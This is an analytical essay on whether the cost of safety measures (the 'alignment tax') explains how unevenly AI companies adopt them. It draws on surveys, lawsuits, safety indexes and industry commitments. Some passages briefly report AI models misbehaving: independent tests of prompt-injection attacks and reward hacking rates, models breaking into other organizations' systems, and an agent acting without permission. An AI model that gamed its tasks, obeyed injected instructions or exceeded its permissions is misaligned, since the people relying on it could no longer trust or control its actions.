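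The claim that the alignment tax decides adoption can be tested if the tax means only a measure's technical cost (*c*), which consists of computing, staff time, lost capability and delay. The other influences then affect *w*, the most a developer is willing to bear. If *c* decides adoption, similar companies that face the same *c* should make the same choice, and measures with a low *c* should spread to nearly all of them. The available evidence can test only this version, and only roughly, because companies seldom publish what a measure cost them.

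The companies being compared also have to be of similar size. A measure that costs $5 million a year takes up about 0.01% of sales at a company with $40 billion in annual sales, but 5% at a start-up with $100 million.

### Customers who want reliable models

A business that builds a product on an AI model suffers when the model leaks its secrets or insults its customers, so it may pay more for a model that doesn't. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei on the "synergies" Anthropic found between its safety research and what companies wanted to buy. A Salesforce executive said the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure.

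Both men had a commercial interest in this account. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did better at tasks they cared about, such as writing code. He also noted that rival models were considerably cheaper, so customers might become less willing to pay extra as the models became more alike. An Anthropic executive explained customers' trust in Claude in terms of whether a model does what they tell it to do. Customers can check this every day, unlike the model's resistance to rare misuse.

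Surveys of the public also suggest that trust and sales are only loosely connected. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Among people who had used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had only heard of it. Zou, who works at the company Profound, takes this to mean that people come to trust Claude by using it. It could also mean that people who already trusted Claude were more likely to start using it.

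Some customer preferences make safety work harder. In an experiment in the same survey, people chose between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and data handling. They would pay about $11.20 a month to keep company staff from reading their conversations. A developer may need staff to read suspicious conversations to catch someone planning an attack, so demand for privacy lowers *w* for such monitoring. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule annoyed businesses for a similar reason.

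Demand for privacy gives companies a reason to protect data from leaks. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. People who used a personalized AI bid more than those who didn't, although the paper's theory predicted they would bid less. No real company can offer such a guarantee, and people may pay much less for a label that promises only a lower risk of a leak. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something for an AI service, but among those who would pay, greater trust was not clearly associated with paying more.

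Customer demand may also limit flattery. In an experiment described in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found a more flattering version of a model slightly less useful and enjoyable. The researchers thought companies might already be setting flattery at the level users prefer. That level is not necessarily the safest, as OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o showed, but demand at least discourages extreme flattery.

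A reputation for safety can have drawbacks too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers, but suggested that Amodei's constant talk of danger might be part of the industry's problem.

### Lawsuits, insurance and bad publicity

Lawsuits raise *a*, the amount a developer saves by preventing accidents. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm in people who then took their own lives. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. These cases are easier to bring than many others because a record of the conversation connects the harm to a particular company. The lawsuits give developers a reason to protect users in distress, but little reason to guard against misuse that investigators can't trace.

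Litigation can be expensive enough to influence a company. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used without permission, and Kahn thought losing in court might have bankrupted the company. But copyright law is much more settled than the law on harm caused by AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it's unclear whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be accountable. A developer that expects courts to blame its customers has less reason to spend money on safety.

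Insurance could give companies a yearly financial reason to prevent rare accidents. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1 billion, and a safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $5 million a year in losses on average, but in most years managers see only the $4 million cost. If an insurer charged companies with the safeguard $4.5 million less a year, the safeguard would visibly save them money every year. The insurer would have to check that the safeguard worked, which would create demand for audits. But insurers set prices largely from past losses, and there are few from advanced AI. There is little public evidence so far that AI developers' premiums depend on their safeguards.

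Bad publicity can have a faster effect, since it doesn't depend on a court. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their models broke into other organizations' systems. When one of Alibaba Cloud's AI agents acted without permission, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited the company with addressing the problem properly. The same reviewers criticized xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people, including minors. They also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. These incidents aren't directly comparable, but a scandal alone does not make a company invest in safety.

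### Employees and leaders

Few people know how to build the most advanced models, so developers have a reason to keep them happy. A precaution is worth more to a company if skipping it would drive away some of its best researchers. In autumn 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* described a growing group of employees who had quit in protest.

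Resignations show that employees care, but also that they failed to get what they wanted while they worked there. They also leave the company with fewer people who would object next time. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worked much harder than OpenAI at its safety culture, though he found serious gaps at both. This is one commentator's impression from conversations with staff, and nobody has measured how much safety culture changes a company's decisions.

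A whistleblowing policy tells employees how to report a danger and promises to protect them if they do. Writing one takes a few weeks of lawyers' time, yet of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed some related information. A company that doesn't want to hear employees' complaints, or doesn't want the public to hear them, has a reason to go without such a policy even though it costs almost nothing. Reviewers also criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

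The convictions of a company's leaders are harder to separate from its interests. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei came to worry while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. He and six colleagues founded Anthropic partly for that reason. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is probably the best evidence of conviction, because it lost a contract and the benefits of refusing were uncertain. xAI made the opposite choice about the same restriction, offering the military its models "without ideological constraints". However, Anthropic also drew criticism for other military work.

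Meta is a partial test of whether leadership affects adoption, because its leadership changed and reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index. The technical cost of safety work had probably changed little in those six months, so the new leaders may well have made a difference. But legal deadlines were also getting closer, and Meta updated its safety framework during this period.

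Leaders' public statements do not reliably predict what their companies do. Reviewers contrasted the statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's uncooperative position on safety legislation. Elon Musk personally supported a Californian safety bill, while his company, xAI, was silent on most policy questions. Statements and conduct did match at Mistral, the French developer that came last in the index. Its leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI, and it published no safety framework.

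### Laws that companies expect

A company that expects a legal requirement next year can save money by preparing this year. It avoids a rush before the deadline and may influence how regulators interpret the rule. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

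Expected laws don't fully explain which companies adopt safety frameworks. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law of any large market, but it still had no framework in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, well before the law required them to.

The effect may be strongest in China, where the line between voluntary and required is less clear. Chinese security standards for generative AI are officially only recommendations, but companies widely follow them because regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Companies may also adapt to draft rules before the government adopts them. A Chinese developer that makes few public pledges may therefore be following the government's expectations instead. Those expectations gave it little reason to test for catastrophic risks, because no binding national rule explicitly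 addressed those risks at the time of the index.

Companies that have already accepted a cost also gain when a law imposes it on their rivals. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported on 30 November that the leaders of both companies had again called for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses.

### The same promises at different companies

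In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in the companies' published documents. Two researchers scored each question separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

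OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last at 13.3%. Some of the individual questions had very uneven results:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports on its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Reports on inappropriate uses of the model | 15 |
| Testing that covers all the named risks | 2 |
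| Safety teams with adequate resources or authority | 2 |
| A program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support for public understanding of AI | 0 |

Every company reported on its model's capabilities, which also helps promote the model. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches the individual company scores it reports. These results fit the narrow version of the claim fairly well, since security costs more than writing a report. But explaining AI to the public is also inexpensive for companies of this size, and none did enough to satisfy the scorers.

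Scores like these have serious weaknesses. A company that protects its weights but keeps the details secret scores zero, the same as a company that does nothing, although secrecy may make the weights safer. Some companies got full marks on watermarking images and audio because their models produced neither. Others barely develop models of their own, so a commitment about weights hardly applied to them. The commitments were also so vague that the two researchers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off date, which may explain part of its result.

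Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the others. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments, so its members may have learned from one another. But they are also the largest developers, and they may have been more interested in safety before they joined.

There is better evidence that a shared technical standard helps. Eight of the companies had models that produced images or audio, and six of those helped run the group that sets the standard for signed metadata. All six scored 100% on marking content, while Apple, which was outside the group, scored zero. A shared standard also lowers *c*, because companies do not have to invent their own methods. The Forum and the metadata group may therefore have worked partly by reducing the alignment tax.

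### Three inexpensive measures

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. Two years later, they had done so unevenly, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's researchers gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies on the American scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The table lists the overall scores alongside three measures a company could have taken for very little money.

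| Company | Overall score | Published a safety framework | Published a whistleblowing policy | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | yes | no | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | yes | no | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | no | no | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | no | no | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | yes | no | no |
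| DeepSeek | 0.47 | no | no | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | no | no | no |

Google and Alibaba could afford a whistleblowing policy as easily as Anthropic could. If technical cost decided adoption, almost every entry in the three columns would be "yes". The four companies without a framework received credit in that part of the index only for signing relevant commitments, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also received a little for their safety teams.

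The overall scores are weaker evidence than the three columns because they depend on the judgement of reviewers the institute chose, who could weight the indicators as they liked. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which a careful company might reasonably decline to do. It relies on companies' own statements, doesn't assess how well they protect their model weights, and predates the pauses of summer 2026. OpenAI's score is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.

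Companies can copy one another's retreats as well as their precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had replaced it. But OpenAI loosened its framework ten months before Anthropic did, so Anthropic can't have started the trend. The companies may have responded to the same competition rather than copied one another.

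### Developers of open models

Developers that publish their model weights are the clearest examples of companies skipping inexpensive precautions. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed the index's section on risk assessment because reviewers found almost nothing to assess. Testing a finished model doesn't reduce its ability, and basic tests cost little compared with training. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but publishing the results would have cost even less than running the tests.

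In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own tests of how models behave as agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attacks that hid malicious instructions in the content a model was reading succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the most prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so it can't have lacked the money for safety measures.

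Closed models also did badly on some tests. xAI's Grok 4.7 exploited loopholes in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's best model. Google had one of the safest models on one test and one of the least safe on another, so the company's overall attitude can't explain its results. The tests measure how models behave, not whether a developer skipped safety training or did it badly.

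A developer of open models also gets less benefit from safety work, because other companies run the model and deal with the accidents, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safety training. These developers have a low *w* even when *c* is small. Customers could raise *w*, because a business that hosts an open model itself isn't protected by the developer's filters. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, said that such a business would want to know the model was reasonably well aligned by default, and he hoped the comparisons would start a "race to the top".

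Comparisons aimed at buyers may make developers more likely to adopt safety measures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index for people choosing between models. It combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. It tests open models without any added filters, as an attacker would use them. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out manipulation, bias and privacy. Buyers who relied on it would reward developers only for the kinds of safety it measures.

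### What is left for cost to decide

Defenders of the claim can accept that customers, courts, employees and laws determine how much a developer is willing to pay, and still argue that cost decides which measures fall below that limit. Uneven adoption alone doesn't refute them. If three hypothetical companies would pay up to $2 million, $10 million and $50 million a year for any one safety measure, they could adopt different measures even though each decided by cost.

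| Measure and yearly cost | Limit of $2 million | Limit of $10 million | Limit of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy, $1 million | adopts | adopts | adopts |
| Run extra tests, $5 million | does not | adopts | adopts |
| Delay a release, $40 million | does not | does not | adopts |
| Strongest security, $3 billion | does not | does not | does not |

The companies behave very differently, but the more a measure costs, the fewer of them adopt it. If research cut the cost of the extra tests from $5 million to $1.5 million, the first company would run them. The advice to reduce the alignment tax would still be sound.

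Safety frameworks support this reply. Five companies in the index had published one, but reviewers found that the frameworks lacked the parts that could force a company to do something expensive, such as measurable thresholds, independent audits and a person with clear authority to stop a release. xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The companies adopted the inexpensive parts of a framework but left out those that might delay a product.

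But real companies don't have one cost limit for every measure, as the example assumes. If they did, a company that adopted a costly measure would also adopt every cheaper one. OpenAI paused its training and spent heavily on monitoring its agents, but for years it didn't add a text watermark that cost almost nothing to run. xAI published a safety framework but no whistleblowing policy. A company's limit can be high for a measure that prevents an embarrassing accident and close to zero for one that annoys its customers or exposes it to criticism.

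When a company is willing to pay more for some safety measures than for others, cost determines which ones it adopts only if the measures differ more in cost than in what the company would pay for them. A whistleblowing policy, a safety framework and a text watermark all cost so little that a large company's choice among them depends almost entirely on whether it wants them. By contrast, no plausible pressure from customers or employees would persuade a company to spend $3 billion a year on the strongest security, so cost alone prevents its adoption. For many other measures, such as safety classifiers and delays of a few weeks, both cost and willingness to pay matter.

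A company's willingness to adopt a safety measure despite its cost can also lower that cost. Anthropic decided to use classifiers while they were still expensive, then did the research that made them cheap. A company that had waited for them to become cheap would have had no reason to do that research. An outsider who looked only at the final cost might wrongly conclude that Anthropic adopted classifiers because they were cheap.
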